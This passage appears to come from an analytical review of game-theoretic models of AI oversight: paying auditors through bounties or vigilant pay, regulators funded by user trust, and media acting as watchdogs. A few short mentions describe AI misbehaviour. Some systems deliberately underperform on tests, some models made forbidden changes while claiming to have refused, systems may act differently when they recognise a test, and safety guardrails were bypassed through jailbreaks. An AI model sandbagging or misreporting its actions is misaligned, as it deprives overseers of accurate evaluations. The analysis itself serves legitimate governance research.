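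Either way, the system ends up with low-quality overseers and with developers that are either always unsafe or conditional, meaning safe only under a high-quality overseer. Conditional developers never meet such an overseer, so they act the same as always-unsafe ones, and developers drift back and forth between the two strategies. An overseer that tries to improve loses money whichever strategy developers use, and others don't copy it. The system spends about half its time with each strategy and almost none anywhere else. The overseers catch no one, so the government pays them nothing and gets no safety benefit.

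A bounty of 2 lets the system leave the state in which all developers are always unsafe. An overseer that invests in quality there earns 0.2, and others copy it. Developers respond by becoming safe or conditional, which leaves overseers with few catches, so they drop quality again. The larger bounty mainly favours conditional developers, which pay attention to the overseer. The system spends about 85% of its time with conditional developers and low-quality overseers, and developers are safe only about 5% of the time.

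A bounty of 2 does sustain high-quality overseers when the risk of disaster is only 0.2, below the dilemma zone. At that risk, skipping precautions earns a developer more even under high-quality oversight (68 against 49 when its rival is safe), so developers stay unsafe and overseers can keep earning bounties indefinitely. But the developers together also earn more by being fast, and the overseers reduce their payoffs from 60 each to about 44. By the model's measure of welfare, which ignores harm to the public, the bounty therefore sustains high-quality oversight only where society would be better off without that oversight.

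Bova et al. concede that adversarial incentives have some appeal in the short run. When unsafe behaviour is widespread, the chance to catch it gives overseers a strong reason to develop better tools, and the government pays only for results. But new AI systems bring new capabilities and risks, so overseers have to keep improving their methods. An overseer that has already deterred the old kind of misconduct earns nothing by preparing for the next kind. Bova et al. compare this to credit rating agencies' failure to notice new risks before the 2007–8 financial crisis. An established overseer that has stopped investing may also give the public false reassurance.

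The paper also lists some problems that its model leaves out. Overseers may exaggerate or invent violations, and they have the most reason to do so when developers are behaving well and real violations are rare. Paying for catches also turns overseers and companies into adversaries, although many of the people who care most about safety work at those companies. And a government might create an adversarial incentive unintentionally, for example through a rating system in which overseers earn a reputation, and then contracts, mainly by reporting violations. Even a government that pays no bounties should therefore check what its overseers are building their reputations on.

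### Under vigilant pay

If overseers again start out low-quality and developers are always unsafe, vigilant pay at first changes nothing. An overseer that invested in quality would usually miss at least one of the two unsafe developers in a race and lose its payment, so its expected payoff would be −0.57. Investing in quality would be worthwhile only if the payment exceeded 1/0.36, or about 2.78.

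The escape from this state starts with the developers. Some try the conditional strategy, which doesn't lower their payoff because there are no good overseers to make them behave differently. Occasionally the strategy spreads through their whole population by chance. An overseer that invests then deters every developer it checks, keeps its payment, and earns 0.2 while its peers earn 0. When one overseer invests, high quality spreads to all the others about a third of the time, and the developers then behave safely.

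With high-quality overseers and conditional developers, nobody gains by changing strategy. An overseer that cuts its testing staff loses the payment, and a developer that skips its tests expects to earn less. The government wanted this outcome, and in the rough calculation it holds about 60% of the time, compared with practically zero under adversarial pay.

It doesn't last, because conditional developers can drift into being always safe. The two strategies produce the same behaviour and the same income under high-quality overseers. A company might, for example, make safety tests a fixed part of every release, whoever the auditor is. If all developers do this, even a bad overseer has nothing to miss, so the government never withdraws a payment and vigilant pay becomes flat pay. A low-quality overseer then earns 1.2 and a high-quality one 0.2, so high-quality overseers disappear.

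Agarwal and colleagues note the same weakness in their game between AI models. Auditing a well-behaved solver only lowers the auditor's payoff, so they change the rewards as behaviour changes.

Once overseers are low-quality, developers again do better by skipping precautions. Conditional or always-unsafe developers then replace the always-safe ones, with roughly equal probability. If conditional developers take over, overseers soon find it profitable to return to high quality. If always-unsafe developers take over, the system doesn't recover until the conditional strategy spreads by chance again.

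In the calculation, the system spends about 33% of its time in the bad state, with low-quality overseers and always-unsafe developers, and only a few per cent in each of the other states it passes through. Drift ends the good and bad states at about the same rate, but only around half of the lapses from the good state lead to the bad one, so the system spends nearly twice as long in the good state.

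Working backwards from the developers' responses, as in the previous condition, would miss these lapses. It predicts high quality throughout the dilemma zone because a forward-looking overseer expects developers to notice if it cuts back. In the evolutionary method, an overseer copies its peers and sees only that those with fewer staff are currently earning more. Bova et al. find that the two methods agree exactly for adversarial pay, but the evolutionary method is more pessimistic for vigilant pay.

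This estimate may still be too optimistic, since the model assumes developers can judge an overseer's quality without lowering their own payoff. Suppose instead that doing so lowers a conditional developer's payoff by 1, as much as its safety precautions do. Under high-quality overseers, being always safe then pays off slightly better than being conditional, so the state with high-quality overseers and conditional developers ends sooner. Under low-quality overseers, being always unsafe also pays off slightly better than being conditional, so recovery takes longer. In the same rough calculation, the share of time with high-quality overseers and conditional developers falls from about 60% to 36%, and the share with low-quality overseers and always-unsafe developers rises from about 33% to 57%. A government that uses vigilant pay should therefore make it easy for developers to see how good their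 overseer is, for instance by publishing its staffing and test methods.

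## How large the payment should be and what vigilant pay assumes

In Bova et al.'s model, a vigilant payment works once it exceeds the extra cost of high quality, which is 1. The examples so far have used a payment of 1.2. A real government would have to choose the amount without knowing how risky the technology is or how much time developers save by skipping precautions. Bova et al. therefore vary the payment and average welfare over disaster risks from 0 to 1 and speed advantages from 1 to 5, treating every combination as equally likely.

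### The size of the payment

Average welfare jumps as soon as the payment passes 1. Larger payments lead more overseers to choose high-quality oversight and leave fewer developers unsafe, but welfare starts to fall once the payment is large enough.

The cause is over-regulation, which means slowing developers down where the benefit of speed exceeds the risk. At a disaster risk of 0.2, developers skip precautions regardless of who oversees them, and they earn more in total by doing so. With a payment of 1.2, a high-quality overseer loses 0.57 per developer and soon gives up, which is the right outcome by the model's measure of welfare. With a payment of 3, it expects to gain 0.08 per developer (3 × 0.36 − 1), so it stays and keeps slowing developers down.

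With these payoffs, the payment should be between 1 and 2.78. Bova et al. seem to put the upper limit lower, because they describe overseers as choosing quality against unsafe developers when the payment is only 2. By their payoff table, an overseer that did so would lose 0.28. Their description would fit a government that withdraws the payment separately for each miss, which lowers the upper limit to 1.67. It seems prudent to use that limit.

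How much over-regulation matters depends on what one believes about the technology. If every combination of risk and speed is equally likely, society prefers speed in about 60% of cases, and only about 27% are in the dilemma zone. As an illustration, Bova et al. assume that large language models carry a risk of around 50% and a fourfold speed advantage. At that speed, the dilemma zone covers risks from 75% to 92%, so paying overseers would mostly cause over-regulation. But if faster development is itself more dangerous, as some people believe, many more of the plausible cases are in the zone.

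### Detection rates and slowdowns

In this model, an overseer's detection rate for unsafe behaviour can be too high. Bova et al. find that developers' behaviour best matches what society wants when the rate is about 0.6, and the payoffs explain this figure.

At the lower edge of the dilemma zone, the speed advantage exactly offsets the risk, and society is indifferent between safe and unsafe development. Ideally, developers would be indifferent at the same point. If d is the detection rate and φ the fraction of the safe speed to which the overseer slows a developer it catches, this requires

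1/2 + d/(1 + φ) = (1 − d) + dφ/(1 + φ) + (1 − d²)/2

The left side is a safe developer's expected payoff against a safe rival plus its expected payoff against an unsafe one, both as shares of the prize. The right side is the same sum for an unsafe developer. The equation leaves out the small cost of precautions and assumes, as Bova et al. do, that two developers caught together get nothing. The speed advantage does not appear in the equation, so the same detection rate applies whatever the speed advantage is.

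| Consequence of being caught | φ | Best detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ban from the race | 0 | 0.45 |
| Half the safe speed | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| The safe speed | 1 | 0.73 |

A weaker overseer therefore needs harsher consequences. The earlier figure of 0.43 is enough at a disaster risk of 0.6, but developers are harder to deter near the lower edge of the zone, where the risk is only 0.33.

With a detection rate of 0.8 and φ at 0.5, developers that are 1.5 times as fast without precautions would take precautions even if there were no risk. Each would then earn 49 instead of 75. Bova et al. suggest lighter restrictions on offenders in this case, since skipping audits will not always be appropriate. They expect high detection rates to be difficult to reach for new technology, so they still advise governments to encourage the highest rate possible.

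### Harm to other people

These calculations count only the developers' own gains and losses. At a disaster risk of 0.2, two unsafe developers together expect 120 per round and two safe ones 98, so society would prefer safety if the expected loss to the public were more than 22 per round. Bova et al. find that oversight improves welfare much more when the harm to the public is large, for example 20% of the benefit of having the technology as soon as possible. Over-regulation is then no longer an important concern, and larger payments and higher detection rates become justifiable.

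The paper also considers disasters that hurt every developer, perhaps through a public backlash against AI. If two unsafe developers each have a 40% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that both avoid it is 16%. This shared risk widens the dilemma zone, but it also makes developers easier to deter because they gain less from being reckless.

Harm to the public is the main reason to regulate dangerous AI systems. For those systems, paying too little is probably a worse mistake than paying too much.

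### Fewer developers, mixed pay and penalties

With 10 developers instead of 50, vigilant pay works less well because chance plays a larger part in which strategies spread. More overseers choose high quality where risks are low, and fewer do in the dilemma zone. Bova et al. concede that auditing may then no longer be enough to protect society. Reducing the number of overseers to 10 does not change the results. However, the model leaves out competition between overseers, and Bova et al. expect that including it would make outcomes worse in a small market.

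A smaller cost difference between high and low quality helps because the payment has less to cover. Vigilant pay fails if the difference exceeds the payment. If the difference disappears, high quality becomes normal even outside the dilemma zone. The difference might shrink by itself if developers pay more for a prestigious auditor or need a credible one to win users' trust.

Combining vigilant and adversarial pay is risky. Bova et al. report that giving overseers 20% of the payment as a bounty for catches completely destabilises good oversight, while 10% only weakens it slightly. The payoff table suggests that this happens because the vigilant part becomes too small, rather than because bounties are harmful in themselves. Conditional developers give a high-quality overseer nothing to catch, so it receives only the vigilant part. With a total payment of 1.2, a 20% bounty leaves 0.96, which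 is less than the cost of quality, while a 10% bounty leaves 1.08. With a total of 1.5, a 20% bounty would still leave 1.2. The vigilant part should therefore be kept above the cost of quality.

A government could also fine overseers for negligence. Overseers gain much less from a dangerous product than its developer does, so smaller fines should be enough to influence them. In Bova et al.'s simulations, a high enough penalty eliminates low-quality oversight for all but the lowest risks.

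Such a penalty could also drive good overseers away. Suppose an overseer pays 5 whenever a developer that it failed to catch has a disaster, and developers are always unsafe, with a disaster risk of 0.6. A low-quality overseer expects to pay 3 in fines, and a high-quality one, which catches 60% of unsafe developers, expects to pay 1.2. High quality is now the better choice, but after its other losses the high-quality overseer expects to lose 1.77 in total. It would do better to leave the business, though the model doesn't include that option. Bova et al. warn that perhaps nobody would take part unless good overseers can expect to avoid large fines, either by detecting most problems or by showing that they did everything possible.

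### If the government discovers only some misses

Suppose the government discovers a miss only with probability m, instead of always. A low-quality overseer facing unsafe developers now keeps its payment either by catching both of them, with probability p_l², or by missing at least one without the government noticing, with probability (1 − p_l²)(1 − m). High quality pays if

r_h + g > r_l + g[1 − m(1 − p_l²)]

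g > (r_l − r_h) / [m(1 − p_l²)]

If low-quality overseers never catch anyone and quality costs 1, the condition becomes g > 1/m, where g is the payment and m is the share of misses the government discovers. If the government discovers a quarter of all misses, the payment must exceed 4. A payment of 1.2 is too small once m falls below about 83%.

Large payments make up for poor discovery, but they are expensive. When m is 0.25 and the payment is 4.2, a high-quality overseer earns 3.2 after costs, only slightly more than the 3.15 earned by a low-quality overseer with unsafe developers. The government pays 4.2 to get the overseer to spend 1 on quality.

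A fine for each discovered miss costs the government less, because only the payment and the fine together have to exceed 1/m. With m at 0.25, a payment of 1.2 and a fine of just over 2.8 are enough. This assumes the government never blames an overseer unfairly. If it wrongly blames a good overseer 5% of the time, the total has to exceed 5. With a payment of 1.2 and a fine of 3.8, a good overseer then expects to lose 0.25 through unfair blame, more than the 0.2 it would otherwise earn.

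Nobody knows what m would be for AI, because people can count only the misses that surface. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that unexpected capabilities often come to light only after release. One released system, for example, gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code.

A government can raise m by paying people to look for what overseers missed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions a competition that found over 60,000 ways around the safety guardrails of 19 AI systems already in use. This also shows how hard it is to define a miss. If every system has such weaknesses, even the best overseer will overlook some, and a government that withdraws payment for any of them would treat good and bad overseers alike. Bova et al. would withdraw it only for unsafe behaviour that the overseer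 should have detected, but someone must still decide which behaviour that includes.

Financial auditing offers another way to discover misses. The PCAOB, the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies, looks for deficiencies in the audits themselves, so it doesn't have to wait for a company to collapse. In the model in *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort* (Liu and Matsuno, 2026), a record of deficiencies affects how closely the PCAOB monitors an auditor. This gives the auditor an extra reason to work hard now. If this also holds for AI, a discovered miss would cost an overseer more than one payment, so a government could pay less. The paper is a research proposal, so this is still a hypothesis.

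### If developers cannot see the overseer's quality

Vigilant pay rewards high-quality oversight because developers see an overseer's quality and behave better when it is high. If they can't see it, one overseer's investment in quality no longer changes what its developers do, and at a payment of 1.2 the overseer earns more with low quality whether its developers are safe or unsafe. Even with unsafe developers, high quality would earn more only if the payment exceeded 2.78.

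A bounty for catches only needs to exceed 1.67 to have the same effect. As in the inspection game, bounties work better when the overseer's quality is hidden, whereas vigilant pay needs that quality to be visible.

Developers can see an auditor's tools more easily than its effort, so vigilant pay is better at getting overseers to buy tools than to use them. This limited view is also a reason not to dismiss mixed pay too quickly, because Bova et al. tested it only with developers that see everything.

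### If developers can pay overseers to look away

The model has no bribery, but its payoffs give a rough idea of how large bribes could be, provided that one unit is the same amount of money for developers and overseers. With a payment of 1.2, a high-quality overseer is only 0.2 better off than a low-quality one that loses its payment, so a developer could buy the overseer's cooperation for slightly more than 0.2. When its rival is safe, the developer raises its payoff from 49 to 60 by skipping precautions under a low-quality overseer, so it could offer up to 11. To outbid the developer, the government would have to pay the overseer more than 12, far above the level at which over-regulation begins.

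Bova et al. acknowledge that developers' rewards to overseers may outweigh anything a government can offer. They argue that a market with many overseers is harder to corrupt than a single public regulator, because a developer would struggle to collude with most of them. They also argue that a separate monitoring authority would help expose collusion. The monitoring authority seems the better protection, because a developer only needs to corrupt the overseers that check it.

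### Private overseers against a government regulator

Bova et al. also compare private overseers under vigilant pay with a government that regulates developers directly. They give the government a detection rate of 0.6 and assume that it is always high-quality. The government makes every developer in the dilemma zone safe, which private overseers don't because they sometimes lapse. But it also keeps catching and slowing down developers outside the zone where society prefers speed, which greatly reduces welfare. Private overseers stop investing where they can't deter developers, because they would lose money. Bova et al. regard this as a failsafe and conclude that private overseers do better when nobody knows how large the risks are.

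The comparison is unfair because the model gives the government no payoff of its own. It assumes that a private overseer must be paid to maintain quality, but that the public regulator maintains it forever, for no stated reason. If officials also preferred to save money and effort, and received a fixed budget, the model would predict low quality everywhere, with no deterrence and no over-regulation. The regulator's perfect record inside the zone and its over-regulation outside it both follow from assuming that the regulator maintains quality, which the model is supposed to explain.

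The failsafe, in which private overseers withdraw when they can't make money, serves society's interests only if harm to outsiders is small. If a developer with a disaster risk of 0.2 could do enormous damage to the public, good overseers would still leave, even though the public needed them. A government that can discover every miss, as vigilant pay requires, presumably also learns something about how dangerous the technology is. It could then relax oversight where the risks turn out to be low, but the model doesn't include that option.

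Bova et al. describe private overseers as a complement to government regulation, not a replacement for it. The government sets the targets and has to monitor developers independently to find out what overseers missed. They write in their 2023 preprint that vigilant pay immediately implies the need for another institution to do this monitoring. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who reads the comparison as a case for privatisation, but it means vigilant pay depends on a competent public body, and the model doesn't cover what would keep that body competent.

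### Estimating detection rates

Bova et al. suggest that a government could infer overseers' detection rates from the reliability of current audits in related sectors. But successful oversight leaves few accidents to learn from. Standards may then rise, and governments may start judging overseers by how well they find small faults. This measure is informative only if similar methods also find large faults.

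Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model the tests themselves. They place dangerous capabilities on a scale, here from 0 to 10, and give the tests a sensitivity at each level. The overseer's estimate of danger is the most severe capability that any test reveals, so it can be too low but never too high. If the sensitivity is a constant k, the chance of failing to notice that a system has crossed a danger threshold is

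exp(−k × distance past the threshold)

With a threshold of 5 and a system at 10, an overseer with a sensitivity of 0.5 has an 8% chance of missing the crossing, and one with a sensitivity of 2 almost never misses it. If they can't afford good tests for the worst dangers, and sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of a miss rises to 41% for the weaker overseer and 9% for the stronger one. If the threshold is well inside the poorly tested range, both miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

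An overseer's detection rate therefore depends on how far a system is past the threshold. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the overseer reaches the desired rate of 0.6 only when a system is 1.8 units past the threshold, whereas with a sensitivity of 2 it reaches that rate at less than half a unit. If developers advance while the tests stay the same, an overseer that was high-quality last year may no longer be high-quality.

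Bova and colleagues could not estimate these sensitivities from real evaluations. Published results show how often an AI system did something dangerous, but not how often the tests would have missed it. Real tests also raise false alarms, which the model excludes, and some AI systems deliberately underperform when tested.

Repeated testing gives a more direct estimate for some faults. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine AI models on 20 office tasks in simulated business software and checked the database for damage after each run. No combination of model and task caused damage every time. In the development phase, 13 combinations caused damage at least once, and a single run of these was clean 80% of the time. The most capable model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, caused damage in only one task, in 5 of 32 runs, so an audit that ran that task once would miss the problem 84% of the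 time.

If that rate is right, an overseer needs six independent runs to reach a detection rate above 0.6. Figures like this would help a government decide what an overseer should have found, since missing a fault in six runs is more excusable than missing it in one. More runs don't help, however, if the overseer checks the wrong evidence. Khurdi found that models from one family made a forbidden change while stating that they had refused, so an auditor who read only the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal.

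They also don't help with dangers that nobody tests for. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) counted how many questions in widely used public benchmarks dealt with the capabilities that concern EU regulators. It found 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and none on evading human oversight, self-replication or AI research. An overseer that relied on these benchmarks would have a detection rate of zero for the last three.

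The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will reveal a new type of failure. It divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 30 types each appeared once in 3,000 sessions, the estimated chance is about 1%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this chance that holds no matter when the tester decides to stop. The paper compares the two methods on random samples from 4,961 recorded sessions, for which the true chance is known.

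An overseer could report such a bound with its findings, and the government could later check it against the failures users encountered. But the bound covers only use that resembles the test sessions, so it is little help in predicting failures caused by determined attackers or by an AI system that behaves differently when it recognises a test. A government could measure detection more directly by planting faults, because it would then know what there was to find.

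## Regulators whose funding depends on users' trust

Bounties and vigilant pay both require a government to find out what a regulator has caught or missed. Another approach ties the regulator's income to how many people use AI, and leaves users to judge whether the regulator does its job. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples: a tax on AI sales could fund the regulator, or a government could spend more on regulation as more people adopt AI.

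In a 2024 preprint, published in a journal in January 2026, Alalawi and colleagues model regulators that receive money when users adopt AI products. In the model, this money gives regulators no incentive to enforce the rules when users trust every regulator equally. It becomes a strong incentive once users refuse products overseen by a lax regulator, provided that enforcement costs less than adoption brings in.

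### Users, developers and regulators

Each encounter in the model involves one user, one developer and one regulator, which may be a public agency or a private overseer. The user decides whether to trust and adopt the developer's product, the developer decides whether to make it safe, and the regulator decides whether to pay for enforcement.

In the paper's main examples, adopting a safe product is worth 4 to the user, and each adoption brings 4 to the developer and 4 to the regulator. An unsafe product gives the user only ε times the benefit of a safe one, and ε can be negative. Safety costs the developer 0.5. A regulator that enforces pays c_R and catches every unsafe developer whose product users adopt. It fines each one 1.5, and each fine costs the regulator another 0.5.

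In the basic version of the model, the regulator receives its funding of 4 whether or not it enforces, so it never gains by enforcing.

### Adding a reward for catches

Alalawi and colleagues then let the government pay the regulator b_fo for each unsafe developer it catches. The gain from enforcing becomes

−c_R + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v)

where x is the share of users who trust, y the share of developers who comply, and v the cost of punishing an offender. If everybody trusts and c_R and v are both 0.5, a reward of 2 makes enforcement pay whenever more than a third of developers are unsafe. Compliance pays developers whenever more than a third of regulators enforce, because the fine is three times the cost of safety.

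These two thresholds produce a cycle. When many developers are unsafe, regulators earn rewards for catching them, and enforcement spreads. Developers start to comply, so regulators catch few violators and stop paying for enforcement. Developers can then save the cost of safety, and violations rise until enforcement is profitable again.

Averaged over a full cycle, a third of developers are unsafe and a third of regulators enforce. The first figure is c_R / (b_fo − v), or 0.5 / 1.5. As in the inspection game with simultaneous moves, a larger reward lowers it and a larger fine does not. (The preprint lists full trust and compliance without enforcement as stable in one case. By its own formula it isn't, since a developer could save 0.5 by dropping its precautions.)

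Paying regulators per catch helps in this model, although it achieved nothing lasting in the auditor model's dilemma zone. It helps because developers here cannot see which regulator they will get, unlike the conditional developers in the auditor model. They respond only to how common enforcement has become, so the first regulators to enforce can collect rewards before developers adjust.

The reward also depends on users adopting AI. If unsafe AI harms them, they may stop, and then developers make no sales and regulators catch no one and earn no rewards. At that point, a regulator that enforces alone loses c_R, a developer that complies alone loses 0.5, and a user who trusts alone gets hurt. In simulations with 100 members in each population, Alalawi and colleagues find that trust never develops in this case.

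### Users who look at the regulator's record

In the last version, users can see each regulator's record and adopt a product only if its regulator enforces. A regulator that cuts back now loses the 4 from adoption as well, so its gain from enforcing is

−c_R + x × b_R + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v)

where b_R is the funding that comes with each adoption. The table shows this gain when all users trust, with a reward of 2 for each catch.

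| Users' trust | Developers | Enforcement costs 0.5 | Enforcement costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every regulator | All safe | −0.5 | −5 |
| Same for every regulator | All unsafe | 1 | −3.5 |
| Depends on the record | All safe | 3.5 | −1 |
| Depends on the record | All unsafe | 5 | 0.5 |

When enforcement is low-cost, funding that depends on users' trust raises the regulator's gain from enforcing when everybody behaves well from −0.5 to 3.5. The regulator no longer needs violations to fund itself, so the cycle stops. It doesn't need a reward for catching violations either, because no reward is paid when all developers are safe. Nobody gains by leaving this state alone: a user who refuses to adopt loses 4, a developer that skips precautions loses 1, and a regulator that stops enforcing loses 3.5.

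The same change makes it possible to escape universal distrust. While all regulators are lax, users who insist on a good record adopt nothing and so lose nothing, and their numbers can grow by chance. The first regulator to enforce then gains these users. Conditional developers similarly let vigilant pay recover from a bad state.

### When evaluations are expensive

If enforcement costs 5, the regulator loses 1 by enforcing, even when every user trusts and every developer complies. Large rewards for catching unsafe developers can at most restart the cycle. Conditional trust may also reduce adoption, because users who would have benefited somewhat from unsafe AI refuse it when no regulator enforces.

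The figure of 5 is illustrative, but Alalawi and colleagues had reasons to worry about costs in 2024. Evaluating frontier systems (the most advanced ones) took large amounts of computing hardware and rare expertise, and evaluators competed with developers for both. The paper recommends building up government capacity and subsidising promising evaluators. Such a subsidy has to lower the cost of enforcing, by more than 1 in this example, because a grant that lax regulators also receive would make no difference.

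Whether a regulator can afford an evaluation depends on how its cost compares with the income from adoption. In the model, the regulator pays for enforcement in each encounter with a single user, whereas a real evaluation can cover a system with millions of users. Expensive tests could therefore be affordable for a popular chatbot. A powerful system that has few customers, or that a company uses only internally, is more worrying because it would bring the regulator little or no income, even if it were dangerous enough to need the most thorough evaluation.

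### Language models in the three roles

Buscemi and colleagues had AI agents play a user, a developer and a regulator, using the payoffs from the model above. The agents chose without communicating, either once or over ten rounds. In each game, all three ran on the same language model, either GPT-4o from OpenAI or Mistral Large from Mistral. The experiments varied the cost of enforcement, the reward for catches and the harm from unsafe AI.

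In the one-shot games without conditional trust, evolutionary theory mostly predicts that users trust, developers act unsafely and regulators are lax. When GPT-4o played the roles, users instead tended to distrust AI, and regulators enforced more often as the reward rose. Mistral Large favoured trust, compliance and enforcement even when enforcing cost 5 and earned the regulator nothing extra.

When users could see the regulator's record, GPT-4o became more trusting and compliant at both enforcement costs. Mistral Large instead switched to distrust, unsafe development and lax regulation, even when enforcement cost only 0.5 and theory predicts full trust.

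When GPT-4o played all the roles over ten rounds, developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while users showed little trust throughout. Mistral Large's agents cooperated less at first but then recovered. In a one-shot test with low enforcement costs and conditional trust, Buscemi and colleagues assigned the agents personalities, such as a strict regulator or a cautious user. Games with both models then mostly ended in distrust.

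Newer models have superseded both of these, and the results provide little evidence about real regulators. Universal distrust is also an equilibrium of the game with conditional trust, so Mistral Large's switch need not be a miscalculation. But an evolutionary prediction is about which strategies spread after many rounds of copying, not what an agent picks on first reading a list of payoffs. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that training data shaped the models' choices. The disagreement between the two models is a good reason not to use either as a stand-in for the public.

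### News media as informal regulators

Users need a source of information about regulators. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds commentators, who can either pay to investigate or make a recommendation without investigating. The paper considers commentators who report on developers separately from those who report on regulators.

In this model, honest reporting by commentators on developers replaces the regulator rather than improving it, because users then never adopt an unsafe product. A developer that skips precautions loses a sale worth 4, which deters it far more than a fine of 1.5. The regulator has nobody to catch and receives its adoption funding anyway, so its gain from enforcing is −c_R and it doesn't enforce.

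Reporting on regulators sustains enforcement, compliance and trust together under three conditions. The money from adoption must exceed the cost of enforcement, the fine must exceed the cost of safety, and investigating must be cheap enough for commentators:

cost of investigating < chance of error without investigating × (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong)

With a 50% chance of error, a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1, an investigation can cost at most 1. This limit assumes that the public always finds out when a commentator was wrong. Catching an overseer's misses therefore depends on catching its critics' mistakes too, since the critics may also save money by not looking.

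Balabanova and colleagues also ran their game with GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Contrary to the theory, the regulators mostly failed to enforce even when commentators were investigating them.

Media pressure can change what companies do without any regulator. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI, which dropped contract clauses that stopped departing employees from criticising it after the news site Vox reported on them. The paper's model has no regulator. Users can always adopt AI, never adopt it, pay for reports that are usually right and follow those, or follow free reports that are no better than a coin flip.

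If every user follows the good reports, developers do better by being safe once

accuracy > ½ × (1 + cost of safety / value of a sale)

With a safety cost of 0.1 and a sale worth 0.4, an accuracy above 62.5% is enough. This threshold is encouragingly low, but users don't keep paying for reports. At an accuracy of 90%, with the payoffs in the paper's main example, a user does better to adopt everything without buying a report once fewer than about 18% of developers are unsafe. Unsafe developers can then return and make good reports valuable again, which is the same cycle as in the inspection game, with users as the inspectors.

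The outcome also depends on the initial mix of strategies. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million initial mixes, and 38.6% of them ended with every developer unsafe and no user adopting AI. Smaller populations could escape that state in simulations where people occasionally try a new strategy.

### Users who check less as they trust more

*Trust or Check?* defines trust as checking less often. Users deal with the same developer for ten rounds, and after three good rounds some of them check only a quarter of the time. If the developer stays safe, these users skip about half of their checks.

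A minority of users who check on a developer can protect the rest. In the paper's main example, a safe developer earns 3.5 per round. An unsafe one earns 3.9 from a user who never checks, but only 0.39 from one who checks and leaves after the first bad round. A developer therefore earns more by being safe if at least 12% of users check. Users who relax after a good start count toward that 12%.

The cost of checking determines whether that many users keep doing it. In the simulations of very large populations, developers stay safe when checks cost little. When a check costs an eighth of the benefit of using safe AI, behaviour cycles between safe and unsafe. At a quarter, users stop checking, developers then exploit them, and eventually nobody adopts the AI. Populations of learning agents that keep experimenting resist this collapse for longer, because some agents are always checking.

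Developers also remain safe without any checks if the penalty for being unsafe exceeds the cost of safety. But *Trust or Check?* treats the penalty as fixed, so it doesn't address whether a regulator would keep imposing it after users stopped checking.

Alalawi and colleagues' conditional-trust model includes the regulator's choice but leaves out inattentive users. Its users either judge the regulator by its record or never adopt AI. Suppose instead that some users trust every regulator and the rest check the record. If everyone else behaves well, a regulator that stops enforcing saves 0.5 and loses 4 times the share of users who check. It is therefore enough for one user in eight to check the record to keep the regulator enforcing.

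However, nothing keeps the share of discerning users above one in eight. While all regulators enforce, discerning users do no better than trusting ones, and they do worse if checking the record takes any effort. Once too few discerning users remain, regulators stop enforcing and developers stop complying.

If unsafe AI harms its users, discerning users do better than trusting ones and can spread again. But if unsafe AI still gives users a fifth of the usual benefit, trusting users get a payoff of 0.8 while discerning users refuse the product and get nothing, so nobody has a reason to become discerning. Users' trust is therefore a poor way to discipline regulators when AI is useful to its users but dangerous to everyone else.

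### Can users tell good regulators from bad?

Users don't have to judge perfectly. If they recognise a lax regulator with probability s and mistake a good one for a lax one with probability w, the gain from enforcing under full trust and compliance is

(s − w) × b_R − c_R

If b_R is 4, the difference between s and w must exceed 12.5 percentage points when enforcement costs 0.5, and 50 points when it costs 2.

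Even the lower figure may be hard to reach, because good and lax regulators have similar records until there is an accident. Before then, users would have to judge regulators by their staff and methods, which is a lot to ask of somebody choosing a chatbot.

The evidence on how people form trust is indirect and rather discouraging. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a study in which general information about ethical AI barely affected citizens' trust. Their existing attitudes, including trust in government, predicted it better. In a survey in Portugal covered by the same review, people considered transparency and strong regulation most important for building trust, but people who want strong regulation may not be able to recognise it.

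Users might rely on certificates instead of making their own judgments. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites earlier studies in which labels had no effect on trust, in one case perhaps because participants didn't understand them. In interviews reported in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), the most popular idea was a label from an unbiased third party, though some interviewees worried that technical measurements might overwhelm or bore ordinary users.

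People seem to react to visible mistakes. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels for AI-generated images, found that users' trust in the labels was fragile when some were wrong. Anyone can notice a wrong label on a familiar photograph, but a regulator's failure to notice that a model can help with cyberattacks may stay hidden for years. A regulator that depends on users' trust therefore has more reason to prevent embarrassing faults than obscure and dangerous ones.

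Alalawi and colleagues suggest making quality visible with a register that shows which evaluation belongs to which AI system, and by having overseers publish their planned experiments before running them. Large business customers, academics and journalists could probably use this information better than the general public. They might be enough if only one user in eight needs to be discerning and if their purchases make up a large enough share of the regulator's income.

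### The temptation to approve too much

A regulator that earns money from adoption also has a reason to let unsafe products through. In the conditional-trust model, users look only at whether the regulator enforces, so they adopt even an unsafe product if its developer has a strict regulator. The regulator fines the developer and still collects its payoff of 4 from adoption. If the reward for catching an unsafe developer is above 0.5, the regulator earns more from an unsafe developer than from a safe one.

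In the model, the regulator cannot keep a product off the market. If it could, it would lose the 4 it gets from adoption whenever it blocked an unsafe product. Fear of losing users' trust might outweigh this loss, but only if bad approvals are discovered often enough. If one in ten were discovered, and the regulator then lost its net income of 3.5 on each later product, the loss would have to last for at least twelve products before blocking became the better choice. Agencies funded by fees from the companies they approve are similarly tempted to let unsafe products through.

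Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance*, link the regulator's payoff to adoption in a safer way. Their regulator gains from adoption only if it regulates and the information that users adopt is true. It also suffers a loss, partly from eroded public trust, whenever it fails to regulate. Its gain from regulating is

share of honest firms × share of users who adopt × market return + direct benefit + loss avoided − cost

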